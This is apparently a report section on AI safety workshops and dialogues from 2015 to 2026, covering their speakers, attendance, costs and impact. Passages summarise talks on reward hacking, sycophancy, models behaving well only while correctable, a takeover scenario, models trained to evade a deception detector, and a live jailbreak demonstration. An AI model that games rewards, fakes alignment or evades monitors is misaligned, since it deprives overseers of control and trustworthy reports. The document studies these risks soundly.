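Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, spoke first. In his *Opening Remarks* (2023) he said the workshop was meant to expose mainstream machine learning researchers to alignment ideas. He hoped it would be a step towards making AGI safety a normal part of their field, and thought it would be useful if guests simply learned what the problems were and why they were hard.

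Sutskever traced both machine learning and alignment back to something like science fiction. In the 1940s and 1950s the founders of machine learning asked whether computers could learn, and expected human-level AI within a few years. They were wrong, and a long period of disappointment followed, known as the "AI winter". Computers were too slow for neural networks to do much, so researchers came to expect little and to admire any progress at all. Alignment researchers looked beyond the limits of current technology and asked what would happen if a system could do science, engineering and AI research by itself, and under what conditions this would go well for people. Machine learning researchers whose programs could barely recognise tiny images of digits found it impossible to take such questions seriously.

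Sutskever thought this scepticism had been justified in the 1990s and 2000s, and perhaps in the early 2010s, but not after that. His account was tactful, because it let sceptics change their minds without admitting they had been foolish. It was also one-sided, because it left out the alignment researchers' own isolation from the universities.

He also borrowed an idea from the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who described experts declaring atomic energy and spaceflight impossible shortly before they were achieved. Clarke blamed a failure of imagination, which Sutskever wanted the workshop to reduce. But in Sutskever's own account of the field's history, the founders of machine learning had made the opposite mistake by expecting human-level AI decades too early.

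In the rest of his talk, Sutskever argued that alignment gets harder as training methods change. A speech recogniser learns to imitate human transcripts, which people understand well, so there is little to worry about. A language model learns from a vast amount of internet text, and nobody knows exactly what it has learned. His example was Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which had plainly not behaved that month as its makers intended. Reinforcement learning adds creativity, as when AlphaZero found new ways to play games that people had studied for centuries. A system that pursued goals in the real world as inventively could find solutions that people did not understand or want. Finally, a future system might write 100,000 lines of code that nobody could fully check.

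### From a traffic simulator to a takeover

People already working on alignment gave the other long talks, and the first day moved from present systems to speculation about future ones. Jacob Steinhardt spoke straight after Sutskever. In *Aligning Massive Models* (Steinhardt, 2023), he said he wanted to connect the failures of current systems with those people feared in future ones. Ngo had told him to talk only about problems, but he also discussed some solutions, partly to show why they did not fully work.

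His first example was a traffic simulator that civil engineers use. A program controlled one self-driving car among many human drivers, and its reward was the average speed of all the cars. A small neural network learned to time its merge onto the motorway, and a larger one merged more smoothly. Past a certain size, the network learned to stop the car on the slip road. No other cars could then join the motorway, so those already on it went very fast, and one stationary car hardly reduced the average. The designers wanted traffic to flow well but rewarded average speed, and the difference mattered only once the network was large enough to exploit it.

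Steinhardt then described a similar pattern in language models. Those with more than roughly 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were more likely to agree with whatever users seemed to believe. Both examples suggested that such problems would get worse as companies built larger systems. This was a good argument for a sceptical audience because it relied on experiments that the guests could repeat.

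Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, gave a more speculative talk about "situational awareness", meaning that a model understands that it is a model, how people train it and what they want from it. She warned in *"Situational Awareness" Makes Measuring Safety Tricky* (Cotra, 2023) that such a model might behave well only as long as people could correct it.

She illustrated the difficulty with a hypothetical result in which a model with 10 billion parameters needs tens of thousands of examples to learn not to flatter or manipulate users, and one with 10 trillion needs about three. The measurements would look the same whether larger models were naturally inclined to be safe or were just quicker to work out what their trainers wanted to see, in which case they could behave differently once they believed that nobody could correct them.

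Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the technique of training language models on human feedback, then spoke about how misaligned systems could take control from humanity. He began by warning the audience that the talk would be "on the crazier end" and completely non-technical. The organisers had left this subject until after the more technical talks, much as Hobbhahn did in conversation.

The second day was more about research. Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, discussed how people could supervise AI on tasks that are difficult for them to judge, and promised ideas rather than solutions (Leike 2023, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*). Chris Olah of Anthropic spoke about reverse-engineering neural networks. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety surveyed research directions and covered risks that had little to do with misalignment, such as inequality from automation, manipulation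 of the public and the use of AI to make biological weapons (Hendrycks 2023, *Surveying Safety Research Directions*).

### The invited researchers' own talks

Guests also gave lightning talks, and *Alignment Workshop Talks* lists nine on the first day and ten on the second. Some of the speakers, including Christiano, already worked on alignment, but many were established academics who related their own research to it.

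Percy Liang of Stanford spoke about transparency and standards for evaluating language models. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon argued for checking the models' output by hand. Aleksander Madry of MIT presented a new approach to alignment using faster "datamodels", which predict how a model's behaviour depends on its training examples. Ellie Pavlick of Brown compared the concepts in neural networks with human concepts.

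Like the Center for AI Safety's prizes for appendices, the lightning talks made researchers work out how their own research related to the problem, but also let them simply relabel that research. It is impossible to tell from the titles alone whether this happened.

Some of the titles suggest that the organisers had not limited the programme to people who shared their view of the risk. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's talk, "More intelligent agents behave less coherently", challenged a common assumption behind the takeover argument, that more capable systems will pursue their goals more consistently. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, recommended focusing on the medium term for both alignment and usefulness. Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google, called her talk "Alignment, setbacks and beyond alignment".

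### Objections from the floor

Christiano met the most resistance. *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023) describes a world in which AI systems run factories, write most code, manage investments and monitor one another, while few people understand what is happening. He thought that if all of those systems wanted to take control, they would probably succeed.

Someone interrupted Christiano early on to object to his claim that people would understand AI systems less and less. Part of the objection is inaudible on the recording. Christiano agreed that people would understand the systems better if there were fewer of them and more human work went into each. But he said the audience could remove almost any single step of his story and some risk would remain. This makes the argument more robust but also harder to refute.

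Another participant asked whether people were already in this position, since a power grid failure could kill a large part of humanity. Christiano accepted the comparison but said the striking claim was that AI systems might *want* to take over. He thought people would probably be fine if every deep learning system turned against them that day.

A third objection concerned what would motivate a system that cheated in small ways to go on to cheat in more dangerous ones. Christiano thought it probably would not progress steadily, because people would catch and penalise the small offences. The system might then learn to behave properly, or to misbehave only when nobody could detect it. He did not know which was more likely.

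The longest challenge came from someone who questioned whether a system had to maximise its reward at all. They suggested it could instead treat everything people told it as evidence about what they wanted, and remain uncertain. Christiano replied that this would depend on what the system assumed at the start and how it interpreted the evidence. The transcript is badly garbled here, but the questioner seems to have conceded that wrong assumptions would still be a problem. Christiano said he did not have time to give a satisfying answer. He put the chance of the outcomes he described at "tens of percent" and expected clear experimental evidence before they became a real danger.

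Near the end, someone asked whether a takeover could start in one country, such as North Korea. Christiano said that small, local failures would be useful warnings, but that if developers trained later systems not to repeat them, the systems might learn that a takeover had to be larger to succeed.

Cotra's audience was more interested in practical fixes. One participant suggested preventing models from finding out whether they were in training. Cotra thought this could help but would become difficult, because a widely used system changes the world, and developers would have to remove every clue that it was no longer 2023. They would also have commercial reasons to give models more information, since better-informed models are more useful. Another participant asked whether larger models really needed fewer examples. Cotra replied that she was not sure, and was claiming only that it would not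 be a reason to celebrate if they did.

These exchanges show that guests could challenge the speakers and that the speakers conceded points. They are weaker evidence of how newcomers reacted, because the transcripts rarely identify the questioners and some were not newcomers. Christiano, for example, paused to take a question from "Jacob", probably Steinhardt. Nobody in the transcripts says they changed their mind, though few people would say so in front of 80 colleagues.

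### What the organisers published

Ngo released the recordings and transcripts on 28 September 2023, seven months after the workshop. The recordings include questions and interruptions as well as the talks, so they are a more open record than exists for Arkose or the Center's social. The announcement linked to a form for researchers who wanted to attend similar events.

FAR.AI's pages for the short talks, *Lightning Talks (Day 1)* (2023) and *Lightning Talks (Day 2)* (2023), have a transcript heading with no text under it, so the contributions of most invited academics are the hardest to study. Cotra and Christiano referred to an earlier talk by "Rohin", presumably the DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah, about systems that learn the wrong goal, but the published programme does not list it.

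The organisers do not seem to have published a guest list, a survey of participants or the cost. The programme lists 25 speakers, but outsiders cannot identify most of the other 55 or so guests. The lack of a survey matters more, because it leaves the workshop without even an equivalent of Arkose's imperfect feedback forms. Without the cost, nobody can compare the workshop's value for money with that of Arkose's calls.

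The workshop got much more of its guests' time than the Arkose calls did. If each guest spent six hours a day there, the total was 960 hours, about five times the length of all 311 calls combined. Some guests already worked on alignment, so the workshop's advantage in reaching newcomers was smaller.

### What some of the speakers did next

Several speakers later held safety posts or took a larger part in the field. The four cases below start from different positions.

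| Speaker | Before or at the workshop | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI, already arguing for alignment research | Co-leader of OpenAI's superalignment team by July 2023 |
| Boaz Barak | Harvard computer scientist with his own views on alignment | On OpenAI's alignment team by August 2026, while still a Harvard professor |
| Roger Grosse | University of Toronto professor already studying how language models generalise | Affiliated with both Anthropic and Toronto by December 2025 |
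| Been Kim | Interpretability researcher at Google | Speaker at the next workshop, in December 2023 |

Sutskever's change was the quickest. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Leike said that he and Sutskever would lead a team that aimed to solve the alignment of superintelligence by mid-2027. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. But Sutskever was already concerned about alignment when he opened the workshop by urging others to take it seriously, and that concern probably explains both his speech and his new role.

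Barak's path looks more like what the organisers wanted. He is a Harvard professor who now works on alignment at OpenAI, one of the companies that arranged the meeting. His online profile lists both positions but not the date he joined OpenAI. The workshop may have introduced him to future colleagues, but he had already thought about the subject. In online discussion at around the time of the workshop, he supported alignment research and thought an interesting technical question was whether systems trained on short-term objectives could develop long-term goals.

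In his lightning talk, Grosse explained how influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a model's output, could help researchers understand what language models learn. *San Diego Alignment Workshop* (2025) lists him, under Anthropic and the University of Toronto, as a member of the committee that planned the December 2025 meeting, so he went from guest speaker to organiser in under three years. But his research was already relevant in February 2023, which is presumably why he was invited, and he may already have had contacts at Anthropic.

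Kim's return for a second workshop is a more modest result. It shows continued interest, but she was already working on interpretability, so speaking about it did not require a change of direction.

The timing makes it even harder to credit the workshop with drawing researchers into safety work. At the December meeting, Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, recalled sensing "a bit of hesitation" when Sutskever argued for taking AGI seriously, though he did not make clear whether he meant Sutskever or the audience (Gleave 2023, *AGI Safety*). Two weeks after the workshop, OpenAI released GPT-4, whose abilities surprised Gleave and, he thought, many others in the field. A few months later, the Center for AI Safety published a statement comparing the risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, signed by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of the leading AI companies, among others. The workshop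 would have been only one of several reasons for a researcher to take up safety work that summer.

Some of the guests who later took safety jobs would probably have done so without the workshop. The organisers invited prominent researchers, many of whom studied subjects close to safety, just as AI companies were hiring people like them. The people in the table were also all speakers, whom the organisers had picked because they had something relevant to say, so they were more likely than the other guests to move into the field.

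The organisers could better estimate the workshop's effect by using their own records to compare guests with invitees who were too busy to come. Some invitees must have declined because of teaching or travel, and they were just as prominent and just as close to the subject. If noticeably more of the guests than of this group had started publishing on safety by 2025, that would be some evidence that the workshop mattered. People who decline may be less interested in the subject, so the organisers would have to leave out those who did not care to come.

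## FAR.AI's Alignment Workshops, 2023 to 2026

FAR.AI, a non-profit that does AI safety research, ran the second Alignment Workshop in New Orleans in December 2023 and has organised every one since. By July 2026 it had held seven, with about 1,300 participants, counting repeat attendees each time. FAR.AI set out in 2023 to teach machine learning researchers about AI safety. By 2026 most of the speakers already worked on it, and several of them worked for governments.

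### Seven meetings in under three years

The dates in the table come from *Past Events*, a list on FAR.AI's website. The attendance figures come from FAR.AI's own reports on each meeting.

| Place | Date | Participants | Conference that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Orleans | 10–11 December 2023 | 149 | NeurIPS |
| Vienna | 21 July 2024 | 129 | ICML |
| Santa Cruz, California | 24–25 October 2024 | 160 | None |
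| Singapore | 23 April 2025 | Over 150 | ICLR |
| San Diego | 1–2 December 2025 | Over 300 | NeurIPS |
| London | 2–3 March 2026 | Over 200 | None |
| Seoul | 6 July 2026 | Nearly 200 | ICML |

Attendance hardly changed over the first four meetings, then doubled in San Diego, which Gleave (2025) called "our largest workshop yet" in *AI in 2025*. The London and Seoul meetings were smaller, but each drew more people than any meeting before San Diego.

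In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (January 2026), FAR.AI said the series would expand from two events a year to three and reach new regions, including Asia and the Global South. Its newsletter *From Discovery to Deployment* listed the third event for 2026 as a Bay Area workshop in "Winter 2026". But FAR.AI's *Events* page lists no Alignment Workshop after Seoul, and its only upcoming events are two policy conferences in 2027, in Brussels and Washington. The closest successor was an invitation-only workshop on research directions, which was planned for 28 September 2026 with researchers from Harvard, MIT and other universities, though FAR.AI does not count it as part of the series.

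Five of the seven meetings took place just before one of the three major machine learning conferences, most likely because this made travel easier. A professor already flying to Vienna for ICML needs only to arrive a day early, and the university or a research grant has usually paid for the flight. The conferences also bring together the people whom Arkose had to look up one by one in lists of accepted authors.

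Holding a workshop alongside a conference also lets FAR.AI add an open event, where researchers without an invitation can meet many of the speakers. In New Orleans, 149 people attended the workshop and over 500 came to the evening social (Tan 2024, *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023*). In Vienna, about 250 researchers came to the social, and nearly 100 stayed for an "unconference" the next day, an informal meeting with 18 short talks and five discussion sessions (Tan 2024, *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024*).

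The Santa Cruz and London workshops had no conference to draw attendees from, but both places are close to where many safety researchers work. *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) names 34 speakers, 12 of them from two London-based organisations, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems.

### Getting an invitation

Anyone can submit an expression of interest, but FAR.AI decides whom to invite. Each meeting has a programme committee, which presumably helps choose the speakers. The Vienna committee included researchers from Google DeepMind, Oxford and the University of Texas at Austin, and a co-founder of the UK institute. For the Seoul committee, FAR.AI chose Kimin Lee of KAIST, a South Korean university, and Xudong Pan of Fudan University in Shanghai. They probably know the region's researchers better than a team in California does.

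The best applicant's account of the process is *My First AI Safety Workshop* (2026), a blog post by a newcomer who went to the London meeting. She had worked in physics and in industry and was moving into AI safety through ERA:AI, a research fellowship in Cambridge. The application form asked about her previous experience, her interest in alignment, whom she hoped to meet, and what she wanted from the event, such as questions to answer or progress to make.

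She estimated that FAR.AI invited roughly 15% of the ERA:AI fellows who applied, and knew of about four who got in. If both numbers are right, about 27 applied, which is too few to estimate the rate precisely. These fellows were also at the start of their careers in AI safety. FAR.AI presumably accepts a much larger share of the professors who apply, since professors are harder to attract and the series was originally designed for them.

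Even so, FAR.AI turned away most of a group whose members had already won places on a fellowship that, by the newcomer's account, accepts fewer than 1% of applicants. Arkose, by contrast, emailed researchers who had shown no interest, and about one in 43 responded.

The questions on the form favour people who know the field. A reinforcement learning professor who has heard only vague arguments about AI risk will struggle to say which alignment researchers they want to meet, and may not bother to apply. FAR.AI can avoid this problem by inviting such people directly, as it presumably does with speakers at least. But the more places it gives to applicants, the fewer it has for people who would not think to apply.

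Selectivity also benefits those who get in. The newcomer was surprised by how willing senior people were to talk to her, and thought attendees trusted one another more because they had all passed the same selection process.

### What happens over two days

The London meeting is the best documented. Adam Gleave opened it by arguing that AI companies and governments cannot hold one another to account because they have no shared definition of a safe system. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind then advised theorists on producing work that people who train models could use, such as testable predictions and methods that need a realistic amount of computing power. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed that independent organisations check whether AI systems meet safety standards.

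Twelve longer talks and 19 lightning talks of about ten minutes each covered the rest of the field. The newcomer found the lightning talks dense and well prepared, and said they taught her new terms quickly. Later in the day she joined a discussion group on interpretability, the subject closest to her project.

One-to-one meetings filled much of the remaining time. The organisers encouraged everyone to use SwapCard, an app that listed all the participants and let them book meetings with one another. The newcomer received meeting invitations before the workshop started, and she booked three or four meetings a day. If all 200 guests had done the same, they would have held about 700 private conversations in two days, more than twice as many as Arkose held in eighteen months. But she may have been keener than most, and most of these conversations would have been between people already in the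 field.

Her project was about machine unlearning, or making a model forget dangerous knowledge. She wanted to know whether current methods remove the knowledge or only stop the model from expressing it. She asked many people why researchers who look inside models usually study activations, which change with every input, more often than weights, which stay fixed after training. Some defended activations, and others asked what she was trying to find out, which she said helped her more than any direct answer. Two people separately sent her to the same researcher, who criticised her project as if he were reviewing a paper. She also met a possible collaborator over coffee.

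The Santa Cruz workshop ran sessions in parallel tracks and kept the evenings for debate. Tan's *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024) reports that one evening session was about why SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models, had failed. The Vienna, Singapore and Seoul workshops each lasted one day. *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) describes more than 40 presentations, including office hours and 20 five-minute lightning talks. A schedule like that gives guests a broad survey but leaves little time for the conversations the newcomer valued most.

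### Off the record, with exceptions

FAR.AI's published rules for *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* match those for London. Everything is off the record unless the speaker agrees otherwise. Speakers who agree may choose to be reported on background, which usually means without being named. The organisers tell the audience when a plenary session is on the record.

Journalists must wear press badges, and the organisers set up their app profiles so that they cannot hide their profession. They may not record or photograph a session unless it is on the record or everyone involved has consented. Only registered press and the organisers may write about the event for news outlets. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose their place or be barred from future events.

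FAR.AI puts recordings of most talks on YouTube after each meeting, but the conversations are private. The newcomer described her conversations in some detail but did not name anyone she had talked to.

The arrangement suits regulators as well as company employees. At the Seoul meeting, for example, an official from the European AI Office, which oversees the European Union's rules on general-purpose AI, made clear on a public panel that she was speaking personally. She would not have needed to do so in a private conversation. But outsiders can judge the workshops only by the talks, and the newcomer thought that "the conversations were where the real value was".

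### Has the series moved from outsiders to insiders?

FAR.AI has changed how it describes its audience. In *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023), it said it ran workshops "to educate ML researchers on the latest AI safety research" and to help them find collaborators and stay engaged. After the London meeting, it said it was committed to events for AI safety researchers, people from industry and government officials, and no longer mentioned machine learning researchers who did not already work on safety.

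The formal statement of aims changed less. *New Orleans Alignment Workshop* already describes the series as a meeting of researchers and practitioners from industry, academia and government to better understand the risks of advanced AI. The Seoul version added "policy experts" to the participants and the aim of identifying promising directions for research and coordination.

The opening talks differed more clearly. In New Orleans, Tim Lillicrap, a Google DeepMind researcher, explained in personal terms why he felt the problem was urgent. Gleave introduced the subject, from Alan Turing and Marvin Minsky to the main areas of research. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor, got GPT-3.5 to explain how to hotwire a car in a live demonstration. All of this would have helped a guest new to the subject. In London, Gleave's opening talk assumed that the audience considered unsafe AI a serious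 problem and moved on to what a safety standard should contain.

San Diego fell somewhere in between. Gleave addressed people "new to this community" as well as those who had been there from the start. He said the past year's progress could mean that AI would soon be able to do most remote office work, or that benchmarks test only narrow, well-defined problems. He called both interpretations plausible, which left room for sceptics.

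The speaker lists suggest the same thing. Of the 35 people whose New Orleans talks FAR.AI has listed, eight also spoke in London or Seoul in 2026. They were Gleave, Hadfield, Vincent Conitzer, Stephen Casper, Lewis Hammond, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Atticus Geiger and Owain Evans, who had all spoken in 2023 about safety, interpretability, cooperation between AI systems or governance. Casper, a safety researcher at MIT, spoke at all seven meetings. Sanjeev Arora and Elad Hazan, two prominent machine learning theorists, also spoke in New Orleans. Hazan's talk applied regret minimisation, a standard tool in his field, to a proposal for making AI safe through debate. Outreach to established researchers is supposed to produce this sort of link, but FAR.AI's reports on the later meetings mention neither Arora nor Hazan.

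Government staff became more common among the speakers. None of the 35 New Orleans speakers seems to have spoken for a government, although people from government agencies attended. Two members of the UK institute gave a short update in Vienna. In London, six of the 34 speakers worked at least partly for a public body, four at the UK institute and two at the European AI Office. In Seoul, officials from the European Union, Britain and South Korea spoke on a panel about governance.

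However, not all of these officials came to talk about policy. The UK institute's four speakers in London presented research, such as an experiment in which AI systems exploited a judge's biases when debating each other. Only the two speakers from the European AI Office spoke mainly about regulation. The institutions are also new. Britain's institute was about a month old at the time of the New Orleans workshop, so there were few such people to invite.

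Location also distorts the comparison. London drew heavily on nearby safety organisations, so Seoul is a fairer match for New Orleans because both workshops were held alongside a conference. According to *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), Seoul still had speakers who worked mainly in ordinary machine learning. Andreas Krause, a professor at ETH Zurich, explained how a model can learn from users' corrections, and Jiayu Shen of the Chinese company Alibaba described its written specification of how its models should behave. The Asian meetings also reached researchers whom earlier outreach had mostly missed. Arkose, for example, recorded only 17 calls with people outside the United States and Europe.

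The hardest problem with counting insiders is that successful outreach turns outsiders into insiders. Aleksander Madry was an MIT professor with an interest in training data when he spoke at the first workshop in February 2023. Ten months later, in New Orleans, his talk was called "Preparedness @ OpenAI". A tally would class him as an outsider at the first meeting and an insider at the second. He might well have gone to OpenAI without the workshop. But if the workshops had worked perfectly, the 2026 audience would consist largely of people who had been outsiders in 2023, and the speaker lists would look much as they do now.

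The speakers have increasingly been people who already work on AI safety, but the audience may not have changed as much, since speakers are a poor sample of the guests. A guest list showing how many people had published on safety before their first workshop would settle the question, but FAR.AI has not released one.

### The case for each use

The argument for inviting outsiders is that someone who has never discussed AI risk with a specialist might change research direction after two days with dozens of them, whereas a safety researcher will carry on with safety research anyway. Holding the workshop before NeurIPS, with well-known speakers, also gives professors a respectable reason to attend.

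This argument was stronger in 2023 than in 2026, because more professors now hear about AI safety without an organiser's help. Outsiders may also waste their places. If half of the 30 sceptical professors at a meeting skip the second day to finish conference slides, FAR.AI could have given those 15 places to people who would have used them.

Gathering insiders is useful when participants know things that others need. In London, Stefan Heimersheim of Google DeepMind presented the Obfuscation Atlas, a project showing that training a model against a deception detector can teach it to evade the detector. A company planning to train its models this way would want to know that early. In Seoul, Chris Cundy of FAR.AI discussed the same project and added that at some settings, this training made the model honest. Researchers at rival companies have few other places to compare such results in person.

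Talks by government officials give insiders another reason to attend. In Seoul, Cozmin Ududec of the UK institute argued that governments without deep technical expertise cannot tell which parts of a company's safety report are sound and what is missing. In London, Simon Möller of the European AI Office explained where safety researchers could strengthen the EU's code of practice for AI companies. An academic may do more for safety by helping to define a vague term in such a code than by writing another paper.

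The main argument against this use is that insiders meet often anyway. FAR.AI also runs ControlConf, a conference on keeping AI systems in check even if they try to subvert their controls, and safety researchers see one another at NeurIPS. A group that always invites the same people can also stop questioning its assumptions, although the London programme included some dissent. Christopher Summerfield, who works at Oxford and the UK institute, compared research on AI scheming to the ape-language studies of the 1970s and argued that circular methods could mislead researchers in the same way.

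Workshops for researchers already in the field would look almost worthless in the Center for AI Safety's quality-adjusted research years, because the Center's estimates for its own events came from shifting people towards more relevant topics. A researcher who already studies deception cannot shift much further. A conversation could still save that researcher six months on the wrong method, but the Center would have to count this as higher productivity, which its estimates did not do. Organisers who relied on that model would therefore choose outsiders even when insiders had more to gain.

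### The money and the evidence

The only public figure for the cost of a single workshop is a $166,500 grant from Open Philanthropy to support the New Orleans meeting. If the grant covered the whole cost, FAR.AI spent about $1,100 per participant for two days, while Arkose spent roughly $2,000 per 37-minute call. Assuming six hours a day, FAR.AI spent less than $100 per hour of a guest's time, and Arkose spent over $3,000 per hour of conversation. However, listening to a lecture with 148 other people is worth much less than a personal conversation. The grant also may not have paid for everything, and another Open Philanthropy grant to FAR.AI, made in August 2023, could have covered some staff time.

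On the Center's scale, the workshop would have done as much good as $166,500 spent on a scientist's salary if it had a one in 15 chance of moving one professor from irrelevant research to the study of trojans. This is a low bar for a meeting with dozens of professors, although this calculation rests on the same guesses as the Center's other estimates.

In January 2026, FAR.AI announced that it had received over $30 million in commitments during 2025, from funders including Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences. Arkose had closed in June 2025 for lack of $200,000. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Arkose's funders, because most of FAR.AI's plans were for research. FAR.AI planned to double its technical team to more than 30 people and start a governance division, and it did not say how much of the money was for workshops.

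The announcement also set goals for 2028: three to five major technical breakthroughs, influence on the safety standards of leading AI companies, and a role in informing key decision makers. None of these goals concerns how many researchers start working on safety, though increasing that number was the workshops' original purpose. FAR.AI did say that its events had "convened thousands of AI researchers and policymakers", but that measures the events' reach, not how many attendees took up safety work.

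Tan wrote that the New Orleans workshop had helped bring AI alignment into the mainstream, and cited positive feedback from participants but gave no figures. It is hard to credit one meeting with that shift, because it came at the end of a year in which interest in AI risk had grown quickly for many other reasons.

FAR.AI's website carries three testimonials. Anca Dragan, who directs safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, calls the workshop her "go-to event in alignment". Brad Knox, the University of Texas researcher who also praised Arkose, describes it as the most productive academic event per unit of time he has attended. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, praises FAR.AI's events and community support in general. All three helped shape the workshops, Dragan and Knox by sitting on programme committees and Bengio by giving the keynote in New Orleans, Singapore and San Diego. Their praise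 is probably sincere, since busy people do not keep returning to events they find useless, but none of them describes a change in their own research.

Knox's path would be useful to trace. He spoke in New Orleans about training language models on human feedback and was on the Vienna committee seven months later. He also had several calls with Gates, and Arkose held its first calls in the same month as the New Orleans workshop, so FAR.AI and Arkose could each claim some credit for his involvement. His existing interest in alignment would also explain part of it.

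The London newcomer's account is more informative because she describes particular conversations and what she learned from them, though she cautions that she had been to only one workshop. She had already joined a safety fellowship, so the workshop cannot have drawn her into the field. At most it improved her project and introduced her to people who could help with it. She wrote the account that same month, too early to know whether the collaboration would happen.

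FAR.AI does not seem to have published a survey of participants, a follow-up on what they did later, or an estimate of how many were new to AI safety. It also has not said how many people apply, what share it invites, or what the six workshops after New Orleans cost. Arkose, which had a far smaller budget, published its response rates and feedback form results.

FAR.AI is also unusually well placed to find out, because it turns away so many willing people. It could choose most of its guests as it does now and fill the last 30 places at each meeting by lottery among suitable applicants. Over seven meetings, it could compare 210 guests with 210 similar people who missed out. If 20 people in each group would have started a project with a new collaborator anyway, the totals would typically differ by about six through chance. If the workshops led one more guest in ten to start such a project,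 the difference would be about 21, which would be easy to see. The lottery would measure the effect only on people keen enough to apply, so FAR.AI would need a separate test for the sceptical professors it invites directly.

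## Small closed meetings called to write something together

The Alignment Workshops produce recordings but no agreed position. Other organisers have gathered senior researchers to write something together, such as an open letter, a consensus statement or a research paper. Unlike Arkose's calls, these meetings result in a dated document that the guests put their names to and outsiders can read.

### Puerto Rico, January 2015

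The Future of Life Institute, founded a few months earlier, held a conference in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. Its *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists a scientific committee of 11, which presumably chose the guests. Three of the 11 were the founders of DeepMind, which Google had bought a year earlier. Others were senior researchers at Google and Microsoft or professors, such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Jaan Tallinn, the institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk provided money and organisational support.

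The organisers invited no journalists and said the meeting followed the Chatham House rule, which normally lets guests repeat what they heard as long as they do not reveal who said it. The institute went further and promised not to share anyone's talk or remarks without permission. It also kept the conference private until it was over, according to the LessWrong forum post *Slides online from The Future of AI*. It later put many of the speakers' slides online.

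The group photograph names 79 people. According to the Future of Life Institute's booklet of biographies, *The Future of AI*, the guests included the machine learning professors Richard Sutton, Tom Mitchell and Thomas Dietterich, several economists, Google's chief lawyer and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Most came from outside the organisations already concerned with existential risk, but 20 of the 79 belonged to the Institute or to one of three other such organisations, so about a quarter of those present needed no persuading about the risk.

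The programme began with overviews and sessions on the effects of AI on jobs. On both full days, the guests had two hours free after lunch for discussion on the beach. At the end of the second full day, Elon Musk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others spoke in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", about whether AI might rapidly improve itself. The organisers of the first Alignment Workshop also left the most speculative subject until late.

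The conference's text was an open letter on research priorities for "robust and beneficial" AI, with a list of research topics attached. A guest from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (2015) reported signing the letter, which had circulated at the conference. The organisers therefore probably arrived with a draft, and the guests may have changed little of it. The letter's broad wording made it easy to sign, because a researcher could want robust AI without having any view about human extinction. Thousands of people who had not been in Puerto Rico later signed it.

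Within two weeks of the conference, Musk gave the institute $10 million for research, and that July it shared about $7 million among 37 projects. This was roughly ten times the main grant that later paid for Arkose's calls. The grants are the conference's clearest result, but Musk might have given the money anyway, since the booklet already described him as someone who had highlighted the potential risks of advanced AI. The conference probably helped mainly by showing him that respected researchers wanted to do such work and had a list of things to study.

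The guests' names are public, so outsiders can follow what they did next. Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, who were doctoral students in 2015, gave two of the long talks at the first Alignment Workshop eight years later. Ilya Sutskever, another Puerto Rico guest, opened that workshop. Christiano was already writing about AI and philanthropy before the conference, so the conference can't be credited with his interest. Sutskever and Musk were also among the founders of OpenAI in December 2015. People concerned about AI risk still disagree about whether OpenAI has made the world safer, so it is unclear whether its founding should count for or against the conference.

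The institute held a follow-up meeting at Asilomar in California in January 2017. CSER (2017), the Cambridge centre that had supported the first meeting, called it a "landmark".

### Scientists from China and the West

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are smaller meetings with a more political purpose. Russell called the first in October 2023 with Yoshua Bengio, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. According to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), the four wanted to build a shared understanding of the risks, inform talks between governments and prepare for cooperation against the worst outcomes, including human extinction.

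FAR.AI organised that meeting. Two people who worked on it, Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, later founded the Safe AI Forum, which has run the series since. The forum began as a project inside FAR.AI and became independent in late 2024, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. The forum takes no money from AI companies.

Heide also co-wrote *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), which draws lessons for organisers from earlier meetings and from the literature on track II diplomacy. Track II diplomacy is unofficial discussion between people who do not negotiate for their governments. Scientists in such talks can explore positions that officials cannot, but they can't commit their countries to anything.

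By June 2026 there had been five dialogues.

| Place | Date | Partner organisations | What the signatories called for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford | October 2023 | Center for Human-Compatible AI (Berkeley), Ditchley Foundation | Coordinated action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Beijing Academy of AI | Red lines that no AI system should cross |
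| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Berggruen Institute | Emergency preparedness, safety assurance by developers, research on verification |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Mandatory safety testing, verifiable red lines, systems designed to be safe |
| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

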